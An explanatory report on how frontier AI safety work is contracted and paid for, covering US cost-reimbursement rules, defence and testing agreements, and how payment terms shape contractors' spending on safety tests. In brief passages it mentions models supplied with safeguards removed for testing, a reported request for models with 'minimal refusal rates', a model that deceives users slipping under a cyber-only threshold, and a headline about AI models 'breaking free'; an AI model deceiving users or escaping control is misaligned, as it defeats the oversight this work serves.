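# Accountability under cost-reimbursement contracts for frontier AI safety work

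## What is a cost-reimbursement contract?

Governments and AI laboratories pay outside organisations to do some frontier AI safety work. These organisations test the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, for dangerous behaviour or abilities, and research how to make them safe. Under some proposals, they would also train models, with safety measures applied during training. The government agency or laboratory that commissions and pays for the work is the buyer, and the organisation that does it is the contractor. A contractor that tests a model or a developer's safety measures and reports its findings is an evaluator.

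A contract between a buyer and a contractor settles the price, who loses money when the work proves harder than expected, what the contractor has to hand over, and how much the buyer may inspect along the way. Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor receives an agreed sum whatever the work costs. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the buyer pays the contractor's allowable costs, usually plus a fee, which is the contractor's profit.

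The United States has detailed public rules for cost-reimbursement contracts in Part 16 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing. The current text is the *FAR Overhaul*, a rewrite that began in 2025. Part 16 covers types of contract. Its rules apply to federal agencies, and none are specific to AI. An AI laboratory that hires an evaluator can write its own terms, though it faces the same choices about cost, profit and risk.

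### Allowable cost, the ceiling and best efforts

The buyer reimburses only costs that meet the five requirements in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Determining allowability*. A cost must be reasonable, follow the applicable accounting standards, fit the terms of the contract and stay within specific limits in the regulation. It must also be allocable, which means roughly that it belongs to this contract or is a fair share of the contractor's overheads. An evaluator's bill might include researchers' salaries, rented computing power and a share of the office rent. The same researchers' hours on another client's project would not be allocable to the contract.

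The contract also includes an estimate of total cost, which serves as a ceiling. A contractor that exceeds it without approval from the contracting officer, the government official who manages the contract, does so at its own risk.

In return, the contractor promises only to use its "best efforts" to finish the work within the estimated cost, under *Limitation of Cost* (1984), a standard clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation. If the money runs out first, the government does not have to pay more and the contractor does not have to continue until the contracting officer raises the estimate in writing. Encouragement from any other official does not change what the government owes.

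The clause also requires the contractor to warn the contracting officer early, in writing, when its costs so far, plus those it expects in the next 60 days, will pass 75 per cent of the estimate. If a job is estimated at $100 million and the contractor spends $5 million a month, 60 days of work costs about $10 million, so the contractor must give notice once it has spent about $65 million. It must also give notice whenever it has reason to believe that the whole job will cost more than the estimate, and it must supply a new estimate. The buyer then has to either find more money or stop with the work unfinished.

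### The main forms

The simplest cost-reimbursement contract that includes a profit is the cost-plus-fixed-fee contract. The two sides agree on the fee at the start, and it does not change with actual cost, though they may adjust it if the work changes. The Federal Acquisition Regulation describes two forms of this contract. In the completion form, the contractor must normally deliver a specified end product, such as a final report, to earn the whole fee. In the term form, the contractor must supply a set level of effort for a set period, and it earns the fee if the government finds its performance satisfactory.

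An award fee depends on the buyer's judgement. The contractor may receive a small base fee, and can earn more from a pool based on periodic evaluations of cost, schedule and technical performance. A board of officials recommends an amount, and a designated official decides it at the government's sole discretion. A contractor whose overall performance is below satisfactory gets nothing from the pool, and money it fails to earn in one period cannot roll over into the next. Award fees suit work too complex or uncertain for objective targets, provided the benefit justifies the extra cost of monitoring. Safety is not one of the three named criteria, so a buyer that wants to reward it would presumably have to include it under technical performance.

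An incentive fee replaces judgement with arithmetic. The two sides agree a target cost, a target fee, a minimum and maximum fee, and a share ratio, which is the fraction of each dollar saved or overspent that falls to the contractor. Between the minimum and the maximum:

fee = target fee + share ratio × (target cost − actual cost)

Outside that range, the contractor receives its allowable costs plus the minimum or maximum fee, and no longer shares in further savings or overruns. An agency may add incentives for technical results, including safety results, or for prompt delivery, but only if the contract also includes an incentive or constraint on cost.

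Some cost-reimbursement contracts carry no fee at all, and in a cost-sharing contract the government reimburses only an agreed portion of the allowable costs.

### One job that overruns by $20 million

Suppose both sides expect a job to cost $100 million and plan on a profit of $8 million, so the buyer expects to pay $108 million. The job ends up costing $120 million, all of it allowable, and the buyer agrees to raise the estimate so the contractor can finish.

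Suppose the work costs the contractor $120 million. Under a firm fixed price of $108 million, the contractor loses $12 million, if it can afford to finish. Under a cost-reimbursement contract with a fixed fee of $8 million, the buyer pays $128 million and the contractor earns the same fee it would have earned without the overrun.

The award-fee version might have a base fee of $2 million and a pool of $6 million. If the buyer likes the technical work but dislikes the overrun and grants half the pool, the contractor earns $5 million and the buyer pays $125 million. Another official could reasonably have granted more or less. The incentive-fee version might have a share ratio of 20 per cent and a minimum fee of $3 million. The contractor bears 20 per cent of the $20 million overrun, so its fee drops from $8 million to $4 million and the buyer pays $124 million. If the job had cost more than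 $125 million, the fee would have stayed at its minimum and the buyer would have paid all of the cost above that amount.

The fixed-price incentive contract is a hybrid that uses the same kind of sharing formula under a price ceiling. With the same 20 per cent share and costs of $120 million, the formula alone would produce a price of $124 million. A ceiling of $115 million limits the price to that amount, so the contractor loses $5 million.

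| Contract | Buyer pays | Contractor's profit | Buyer's part of the overrun | Contractor's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm fixed price | $108m | −$12m | $0m | $20m |
| Fixed-price incentive, $115m ceiling | $115m | −$5m | $7m | $13m |
| Cost plus incentive fee, 20% share | $124m | $4m | $16m | $4m |
| Cost plus award fee, half the pool | $125m | $5m | $17m | $3m |
| Cost plus fixed fee | $128m | $8m | $20m | $0m |

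Congress bans federal agencies from using one further form, the cost-plus-a-percentage-of-cost system, in which the fee is a percentage of whatever the work costs. At 8 per cent, the contractor in this example would earn a fee of $9.6 million, $1.6 million of it because of the overrun. People sometimes use "cost-plus" as if it always meant this system.

Congress also limits the size of a fixed fee. Under the U.S. Code's *Cost contracts*, the fee may not exceed 15 per cent of estimated cost for experimental, developmental or research work, or 10 per cent for most other work. For architects and engineers on public works, the limit is 6 per cent of the project's estimated cost. The U.S. Code's *Contracts awarded using procedures other than sealed-bid procedures* sets the same percentages for the armed forces, and the rewritten Federal Acquisition Regulation keeps all three. The percentages apply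 to the estimate at the time of signing, so an overrun does not raise the limit. On the $100 million job, the fee could be at most $15 million if the work counts as research and $10 million if it does not. Research into new safety methods seems to qualify for the higher limit, but routine testing of finished models is less certain to. Neither statute sets a percentage for award fees or incentive fees.

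The term "fixed price" can also mislead, because a firm-fixed-price, level-of-effort contract pays for effort rather than results. The contractor receives a set sum for a set amount of work, usually an investigation or study that ends in a report. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, officials assessing a contractor's cost risk treat this contract as if it were cost plus fixed fee, except in unusual circumstances. A good deal of AI testing could fit this description, with a set number of experts working for a set number of weeks and then delivering a report.

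### Why buyers choose reimbursement, and when US agencies may

A fixed price works when the buyer can describe what it wants and both sides can estimate the cost. Much safety research meets neither condition. An evaluator starting work on a new model does not know which behaviours it will find, and one odd result in the second week may require three months of follow-up. Bidders asked for a fixed price add a large margin to cover such surprises or, if they are careless, bid low and hope that none occur. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the buyer pays for unexpected work only if it turns out to be needed.

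The American rules follow this reasoning closely. A contracting officer may use a cost-reimbursement contract only when the agency cannot define its requirements well enough for a fixed price, or when uncertainty about the work prevents a sufficiently accurate estimate of its cost. Even then, the Federal Acquisition Regulation sets further conditions:

- An official at least one level above the contracting officer has approved a written acquisition plan.
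- The contractor's accounting system can separate the costs of this contract from its other costs.
- The agency has enough staff and other resources to award and manage the contract, including a representative to monitor performance and cost controls.
- The purchase is not of a commercial product or service.
- For contracts above a set value, the head of the agency has approved a written justification, although research and development contracts are exempt.

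Under the condition about commercial services, federal buyers might have to pay a fixed price to an evaluator that sells the same battery of tests to every customer at a list price. The rules also discourage agencies from continuing to use reimbursement once experience gives them a basis for firmer pricing. Experience probably provides that basis for a standard test that an evaluator has run on ten models, but not for a first attempt to detect a new kind of deception. The White House's April 2026 order, *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting*, made fixed prices the default but still allows reimbursement in research.

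The current text is a rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) set off by an executive order of April 2025. Agencies have adopted it through class deviations, which authorise them to depart from the codified regulation. The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, did so in its *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 16*, for example. Formal rulemaking is still to come. In *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402*, Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues (2026) asked agencies to update their deviations by 15 July 2026 and encouraged them to keep these in force until the regulation itself changes. The codified and rewritten texts differ little on the basic questions. The codified *Subpart 16.3* has the same two grounds for reimbursement in slightly different words, and the rewritten *RFO Part 31 Model Text* (2025) keeps the sections on allowable, reasonable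 and allocable cost.

### Reimbursement, oversight and indemnity

Critics and defenders of cost-reimbursement contracts often argue about three arrangements at once, though a buyer can agree to any of them without the others. The first is reimbursement itself, which determines who pays for the work. The second is limited oversight, where the buyer sees little of what the contractor does. The third is indemnity, a promise by the buyer to pay for harm for which the contractor would otherwise be liable. The contracts of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, combined reimbursement with indemnity, which may be why people still mention the two together.

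Under American law, cost-reimbursement contracts are supposed to come with more oversight. The U.S. Code gives an agency the right to inspect the plans and audit the books of a contractor on a cost or cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, and Part 16 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation forbids such a contract unless the agency has people to monitor it. When oversight is thin despite these rules, it is because the agency has too few staff, its staff lack the expertise to judge the work, or secrecy keeps them out. Audits are also limited, because an auditor can establish that an evaluator spent 4,000 hours on a model without knowing whether the evaluator tested for the right problems.

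Reimbursing a contractor's costs is different from indemnifying it. If a contractor's mistake injures a third party, the claim may far exceed the value of the contract, and agreeing to pay "allowable costs" does not by itself commit the buyer to covering it. But the buyer may pay for some mistakes without having promised indemnity, because a contractor may be able to charge for repairing its own faulty work if the cost meets the five requirements.

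All three questions come up together at government-owned, contractor-operated laboratories. The model dates from the Manhattan Project, when the federal government asked the University of California to run what is now Los Alamos National Laboratory. The government owned the site, buildings and equipment, and the university supplied the employees and managers. The Department of Energy and its predecessors repeated the arrangement at other laboratories and at production plants, some of them run by private companies. AT&T, for example, ran Sandia National Laboratories until Lockheed Martin took over in 1993. The department calls the agreement a management and operating contract. Under it, the people who know what happens day to day in the government's facilities work for the contractor.

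### Four tests of accountability

Whether a contractor is accountable, then, depends on more than the way it earns its money. Four questions can be put to any contract, whatever its form:

1. Does someone have a stated duty to do the thing that matters?
2. Can the buyer see whether they have done it?
3. Does a failure have a consequence, such as a smaller fee or the loss of future work?
4. Who bears the loss when things go wrong?

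An agency might use the term form of a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract to hire an evaluator to find out whether a new model would help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The evaluator's stated duty is to supply a team of a certain size for six months. The term form alone does not oblige it to find the danger if one exists. The agency can check timesheets and computing bills, but a report of "no serious findings" looks much the same after a careful search as after a lazy one. If a missed danger comes to light a year later, the agency has already paid the fee, and the consequence it still controls is whether to hire that evaluator again. The loss falls on the agency, the developer or the public, depending on the contract and liability law.

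If the same job, with the same report at the end, is done under a firm-fixed-price contract, the evaluator pays for any extra weeks of testing instead of the agency. The agency sees no more of the search than it did under the cost-reimbursement contract, and it gives up the audit right that contract included.

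## Which frontier AI safety work is contracted out, and on what terms?

None of the best-known US government agreements on frontier AI is a cost-reimbursement contract for training a frontier model. The four largest pay a fixed amount and are other transaction agreements, which are used for research and prototypes and fall outside the standard procurement rules. The federal agreements for testing models before release appear to involve no payment. The Department of Energy's national laboratories are normally reimbursed for their costs, but their largest AI programme is about using AI in science rather than making AI safe. Classified or unannounced agreements may differ.

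| Arrangement | Form | Payment | What the government may inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Other transaction agreement | Fixed amount, up to $200m each | Whatever the two sides negotiated, much of it secret |
| Federal testing of five developers' models | Testing agreement | None known | Models before and after release, some with safeguards removed |
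| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary framework | None known | Cyber capabilities, with up to 30 days' early access |
| AI research at Department of Energy laboratories | Management and operating contract | Costs reimbursed | The government's own sites and the contractor's books |

### The 2025 defence agreements

The Department of Defense set up these agreements through its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). In July 2025 the office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). Safety work was one part of a much broader project to build prototypes of AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks for the armed forces, in fields from combat to office administration.

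The daily contract notices give the payment terms in one phrase. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) describes OpenAI's award as a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement", and its *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) uses the same phrase for Anthropic, Google and a company called AIQ Phase LLC. AIQ Phase is presumably an arm of xAI, because CDAO named xAI as a partner the same day and no other award matches.

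As under any fixed price, the company bears any overrun unless the two sides change the deal. But the department committed only $1,999,998 to each company at signing, about 1 per cent of the ceiling, so the sums at stake were small at first. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, an entry in a commercial database of federal awards, still showed about $2 million for OpenAI at the end of March 2026, although the department had extended the agreement to June 2027. The entry for Anthropic, HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014*, showed the same sum in August 2025. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command* describes a separate $3.5 million contract for "AI platform training", from which OpenAI had received more than from its frontier AI agreement. The database may miss some payments, particularly for classified work, but the combined $800 million is a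 ceiling, not a record of spending.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the tasks. It draws on more than 400 pages of contract records that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. All four companies agreed to hold "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they would predict the dangers of upcoming models and features so the department could prepare. They also agreed to brief officials on how well their models perform, comment on the department's plans for AI and take part in simulations of real situations. Google was to lead seminars on responsible use. In return, the companies could receive test datasets and briefings on military operations, threats and plans.

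The companies' stated duty is to hold the exercises, and nothing in the published passages ties their pay to whether a forecast is thorough or accurate. The department would also struggle to tell whether a forecast is candid, since it knows less than the companies do about their unreleased models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that trusting companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest, and she wants independent assessment instead. The companies' forecasts may still be useful, because nobody else knows as much about their next models, but they are a poor substitute for a test by someone with no commercial interest in the models.

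Later versions of the agreements added deliverables, but the department blacked out their descriptions on grounds of military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. On 27 February 2026, the department extended OpenAI's agreement to classified networks, a step that Anthropic had refused in a dispute over limits on military use. The new text provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military. It also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the department blacked out entirely. The released records for Google and xAI contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified networks, which may contain one.

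One of OpenAI's deliverables was "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". One version of the contract defined these as models for national security with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom refuse a request. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a government lawyer first confirmed that version as the signed contract and later withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI said it was a draft and that the company had rejected the phrase. When the article appeared in September 2026, the department had not released the version it considered correct. The February text has the same heading, but everything under it is blacked out. The public therefore does not know which behaviour counts as a pass when OpenAI tests its own models for the department.

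### What an other transaction agreement leaves out

Other transaction agreements are exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, so their terms are whatever the two sides negotiate, according to Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University (*What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, Washington Technology).

Most of the rules that govern a cost-reimbursement contract do not apply automatically to an other transaction agreement, including the five requirements for an allowable cost and the condition about the contractor's accounting system. HigherGov lists OpenAI's agreement as "Exempt" from the Cost Accounting Standards, the federal rules on how contractors assign costs to contracts. For many large negotiated contracts, the standard rules also require the contractor to certify that the cost figures behind its price are accurate,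 complete and current, and to let the agency's auditors check them. Under an other transaction agreement, the agency gets these protections only if it asks for them and the company agrees.

When the amount is fixed, the department does not need to audit OpenAI's engineering hours, because they do not change the bill. But the department has a harder time judging whether the price was fair, although the database lists both OpenAI's and Anthropic's awards as competed, which gives some protection.

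For safety, access to test results, incident records and the models themselves matters more than cost audits, which show little about the quality of the work. The department would need separate rights to that access. An other transaction agreement can include them, and an agency can demand more access than a standard contract would give it. If the 2025 agreements contain such rights, they are probably in the passages the department blacked out.

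The alternatives can be worse for the buyer. Washington Technology lists several other ways in which agencies acquire AI:

- When an agency buys AI as a commercial product, it starts from the vendor's usual terms, and the regulation limits what it can add.
- When it orders from a schedule that the General Services Administration has negotiated, it inherits the terms of the master agreement.
- When AI arrives as a new feature of office software, the existing software licence usually governs it.
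- A fully negotiated procurement under Part 15 of the regulation gives an agency the most freedom within the standard rules, but it is slow, and agencies often avoid it for AI.

Tillipman argues that agencies choose the fast commercial routes and then struggle to secure transparency requirements, audit rights and protection against dependence on one vendor. An other transaction agreement avoids this problem if the agency's negotiators know which terms to ask for.

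By OpenAI's account of its 2026 agreement, the contractor monitors the buyer. The company says that it runs the models on its own cloud, keeps "full discretion" over the safety software around them and uses automated classifiers to check how the military uses them. It is unclear from the published excerpts whether the department can inspect that software or overrule it when it blocks a lawful use.

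### Testing agreements without a buyer

The government also tests frontier models itself, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. CAISI has testing agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda of understanding in 2024 that gave CAISI's predecessor access to new models before and after release, as SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute* reported. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, by which time CAISI had also renegotiated the earlier agreements, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

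CAISI seems to have considerable access to developers' models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can also measure capabilities the safeguards would normally block. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

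NIST mentioned no payment in either direction and did not publish the agreements with its announcement. It seems that the public pays for the testers, each developer provides its model, and no money changes hands between them. Under this arrangement, the evaluator does not depend on fees from the company it tests, but the government has no fee to withhold if a developer delays access or supplies an incomplete model. Without the text of the agreements, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer must submit every new model or may choose which ones to share.

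CAISI has made a different kind of agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for secure computing across organisations. Under this type of research agreement, a federal laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and services but not cash. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* describes joint research into testing AI systems when the model, the data or the test questions must stay confidential. Such testing methods could let a buyer or a regulator check work that has to stay secret. AI laboratories also hire evaluators under private contracts, where confidentiality is also a problem.

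### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by praising the AI industry and rejecting "overly burdensome regulation", but the order gives several agencies new work on frontier models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order is based on a view of AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

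The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a law firm's summary, explains that these agencies also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They had until 1 August 2026 to design a voluntary framework through which developers deal with the government before releasing a model, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*.

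Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to a first group of "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. The order expressly disclaims any power to license models or require approval before release, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The government gets access to the model but does not contract for a service. Its classified measurements cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that deceives its users but is poor at hacking could stay below the threshold.

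In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu also objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. The agencies have published no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Liu proposes that NIST publish such criteria and that the Department of Defense bring in federally funded research and development centres as assessors. Private bodies such as MITRE and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology run these centres under long-term government sponsorship.

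That proposal would contract out part of the government's own testing. The centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and suitable staff. Their sponsors restrict the work they may do for others, so they do not rely on fees from AI developers. However, they depend on the agencies whose standards they would be checking, which might make them reluctant to criticise.

The government is also secretive about its dealings with developers more generally. In August 2026, a few days after the framework was due, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House and AI companies were working on safety measures they had not made public, and that lawmakers had criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

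### Reimbursed AI work at the national laboratories

The Department of Energy uses a more traditional arrangement, reimbursing the contractors that run most of its national laboratories. AI research by their staff normally falls under the same management and operating contracts as their other work. The largest current programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes it as a joint effort of the laboratories, companies, universities and 15 federal agencies.

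In July 2026 the department chose the first 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, according to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), a Chinese account of the programme. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits 4. The White House put the federal commitment at more than $5 billion. Huxiu stresses that the aim is not to train a larger chatbot. The fields it names include nuclear energy, fusion, new materials and quantum computing, but not AI safety.

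The 87 projects that laboratories lead are the clearest case of cost reimbursement for advanced AI work in the United States. But we can learn little from them about how reimbursement affects frontier AI safety, because the researchers are mostly applying AI to physics and engineering. The universities and companies may also have different payment terms from the laboratories.

Governments outside the United States also pay for AI safety work. Britain's AI Security Institute gives grants to outside researchers, and the European Commission's AI Office has invited bids for technical help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models. A grant usually covers eligible costs and leaves no profit, much like a cost-reimbursement contract without a fee. A tendered service contract can have a fixed price or reimburse costs. The American agreements do not show which terms the British and European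 bodies chose or what those bodies may inspect.

### Would the government lead a frontier project?

Under all of these arrangements, companies decide whether to train a frontier model. Some writers expect that to change. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the United States would have some form of government project to build human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. Other researchers have assumed that such a project is plausible and made recommendations for it. A government that led one would have to choose who does the work and how to pay them.

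The most systematic forecast comes from a 2025 workshop held by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and described in *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*. The organisers asked about the first AI system that makes leading research teams ten times faster at improving AI algorithms. Under the workshop's definition, a project is government-led only if the government decides when to start and stop developing the system and also acquires the finished model. Neither the defence agreements nor Executive Order 14409 comes close to meeting this definition, because neither gives the government control over training.

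The organisers invited 26 people, of whom 11 came: six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. Each participant first made a private forecast with written reasons. They then read one another's forecasts, looked at data on 35 past American innovations, discussed their disagreements and forecast again. The organisers averaged the final answers.

On average, the participants gave a 34 per cent chance that a government-led project would build the system, assuming that someone in the United States builds it by the end of 2035. The policy experts gave it 40 per cent and the forecasters 28. The participants also divided the total among five ways of organising the work.

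| Form of project | Probability | Share of the 34% |
|---|---|---|
| A consortium of two or more laboratories | 14% | 41% |
| A single private contractor | 9% | 26% |
| A single government laboratory | 4% | 12% |
| A company's project, nationalised midway | 4% | 12% |
| A company under legal compulsion | 3% | 9% |

The 9 per cent could understate the role of contractors. The organisers counted Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory as a government laboratory because the Department of Energy owns it, but a private partner operates it. A project there would probably run under a management and operating contract that reimburses costs. A consortium could also include private companies under contract. The three forms that seem most likely to involve contracts total 27 per cent, but the participants did not forecast payment terms, so this figure is an upper limit for voluntary contracting, not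 an estimate of cost reimbursement.

Participants thought that competition with China and the government's history of leading ambitious projects made a government-led effort more likely. They thought that the speed of AI development, the difficulty of obtaining large budgets, and a political preference for private business made it less likely. Their estimate was lower than one based on history alone, since a simple model that gave equal weight to all five groups of past cases gave 59 per cent. The government led 78 per cent of the very large projects in the organisers' data but only 23 per cent of past AI developments.

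These forecasts deserve modest weight. The average 90 per cent confidence interval ran from 11 to 61 per cent, and the discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. Only eleven people took part, and they met before the defence dispute and the executive order of 2026. Forecasters on Metaculus gave only 13 per cent to a similar question with different definitions. Still, a one-in-three chance is high enough to justify working out the contract terms in advance.

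The administration's announcements in autumn 2026 covered coordination and law enforcement. In October President Trump unveiled a "Super Intelligence Force", a four-member team under Jay Clayton that will coordinate the government's AI efforts (Gulf News, *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, 2026). In November the Department of Justice created a task force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. Neither body has announced a plan to train a model. Attorney General Todd Blanche said development would "continue to be powered by American innovators" (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026).

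## How does the way a contractor is paid change what it spends on safety?

The formula for an incentive fee also gives the contractor's profit under a fixed fee or a fixed price:

profit = fee + s × (target cost − actual cost)

The share ratio, s, is 0 under a fixed fee and 1 under a fixed price. Under an incentive fee, it is between 0 and 1 as long as the fee is between its minimum and maximum. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Market Failures and Public Policy*, Tirole (2014) writes the same rule as t = a − bC, where t is the contractor's net return, a is a fixed payment, b is the share ratio (s above) and C is the actual cost. Economists call a contract with a high share ratio "high-powered".

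### A $10 million safety test

Suppose a contract to train a model has a target cost of $200 million, which includes $10 million for a safety test, and a separate fee of $12 million. The test requires the contractor to search the finished model for dangerous abilities, but the buyer cannot verify how thoroughly it searched. If the contractor skips the test and submits a plausible report, the job costs $190 million. The buyer may notice the saving, but cannot tell whether it came from a skipped test or from good management.

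| Contract | s | Profit with the test | Profit without it | Contractor's gain | Buyer's saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | 0 | $12m | $12m | $0m | $10m |
| Incentive fee | 0.2 | $12m | $14m | $2m | $8m |
| Fixed price | 1 | $12m | $22m | $10m | $0m |

Under a cost-reimbursement contract with a fixed fee, the contractor gains nothing by dropping the test, because the $10 million saved goes to the buyer, who may be pleased. Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor keeps the $10 million and the buyer still pays $212 million.

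Suppose the buyer adds a $4 million award fee for delivering on time, and running the test would make the job late. The contractor would now gain $4 million by dropping the test under a fixed fee, $6 million with a 20 per cent share of costs, and $14 million under a fixed price. In general, the gain is s × k + A, where s is the contractor's share of costs, k is the cost of the test and A is any fee that running it would forfeit.

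A fully reimbursed contractor has no reason to save the buyer's money, but it still wants the $4 million. The Department of Energy's award fees at Rocky Flats, a nuclear weapons plant, favoured production in much the same way. Tying the $4 million to the test instead would not solve the problem, because the contractor could collect it by submitting the plausible report.

### Why buyers make contractors share costs

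*Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (Laffont and Tirole, 1986) gave the standard explanation of why buyers use other payment terms when a fixed fee would remove the reason to cut the test. *Jean Tirole* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2014), a background paper for that year's economics prize, sets out a simple version of the model.

A government buys one good from one firm. It sees the final cost, C = β − e, but not β, the underlying cost that only the firm knows, or e, the manager's effort to reduce it. The more effort the manager makes, the more unpleasant further effort becomes, so ideally the manager would keep cutting costs until saving one more dollar took a dollar's worth of effort. A fixed price produces this result because the firm keeps each dollar it saves. Under full reimbursement, the manager makes no effort.

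However, a fixed price must be high enough for a firm with high costs to accept. Suppose one evaluator could do a job for $150 million and another for $200 million, and the agency does not know which one it is dealing with. A price that covers the more expensive evaluator gives the cheaper one an extra $50 million, which economists call an information rent. The government wants to keep this rent down because it has to raise the money through taxes, which do some economic damage.

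Laffont and Tirole's solution is a menu of contracts. Each firm announces its expected cost, which determines its lump sum and share ratio. The firm with the lowest costs chooses a fixed price, while the others choose contracts that reimburse part of any overrun. Rogerson later found that, under certain assumptions, a menu of just two contracts, one fixed-price and one fully reimbursed, could capture at least three quarters of the benefit. An agency could offer evaluators the same choice and learn something about their costs, but not about how carefully they would search.

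Tirole also warns that a firm has more reason to win over its regulators when its rents are large. He advises against powerful incentives where officials are not independent of the industry and competition is weak. His warning seems to apply to frontier AI, where there are few developers and the agencies that test their models rely on them for access.

### When the buyer cannot judge the work

The simple model treats the quality of the good as fixed. Laffont and Tirole allow it to vary in later work, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences also describes. The buyer can write quality into the contract if outsiders can verify it. Otherwise, the best contract depends on when customers can judge it. If they can judge a good before buying it, a regulator can encourage quality by rewarding the firm for higher sales. Customers can judge "experience goods" only after buying them.

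When the contractor is supplying an experience good, whose quality the buyer can judge only after buying it, the cost-sharing rule has to serve two conflicting aims, low cost and high quality. A buyer who cares a great deal about quality should therefore choose a lower share ratio, so that the contractor bears less of the cost, and accept higher costs. A safety test is at best an experience good, because the buyer may not learn for years, if ever, that it missed something. Tirole points out that a buyer who still wants strong cost incentives has to monitor quality more closely.

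Even a contractor with plenty of money has a limited number of good researchers, and a bonus can draw them away from safety. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study a worker who divides attention among several tasks when the employer can measure some better than others. As Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) summarize the result in *The Proper Scope of Government*, strong incentives to pursue one objective, such as profit, can lead the worker to neglect others, such as quality.

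In the example, the buyer can measure the delivery date to the day but can hardly measure how thorough the search is. The contractor will therefore tend to put its best people on whatever is holding up delivery. The buyer may do better to weaken the reward for on-time delivery, or to give the search to a separate evaluator with no stake in the delivery date. But if the buyer pays that evaluator for each test it completes, the evaluator has a reason to run many quick tests and few difficult ones.

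### Work that nobody planned

The $10 million test was planned, but the form of contract also affects how easily the contractor can respond to a surprise. *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) treats the completeness of a specification as the buyer's choice. A buyer who spends more on describing the job before signing faces fewer changes later. Simple jobs are cheap to describe in full, so a fixed price suits them. Descriptions of complex jobs still have gaps, and each gap may lead to a renegotiation.

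Changing the work partway through is harder under a fixed price because the two sides must agree on a price for the change, and the contractor knows more about what it will cost. Under reimbursement, the contractor can make the change and bill for it. Bajari and Tadelis therefore expect buyers to combine fixed prices with detailed specifications, and reimbursement with looser ones.

Suppose an unexpected result would take another $10 million to investigate properly. If the target cost stays the same, a contractor on a fixed fee pays none of this, and one with a 20 per cent share pays $2 million. Under a fixed price, the investigation takes $10 million of the $12 million profit, so the contractor will want to change the contract before starting. By the time the two sides agree, the model may already be in use. The reimbursed contractor can start at once if it has room under the cost ceiling.

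Defence companies have lost a lot of money by accepting fixed prices for weapons that were hard to specify. Boeing lost about $7 billion on the KC-46 tanker aircraft and now says it will not bid for fixed-price development work, according to Miller and Clift's (2025) master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *An Economic Analysis on Risk Sharing, Incentivization, and Defense Procurement Contract Design*. The defence company L3Harris refuses such work when the specifications are unsettled.

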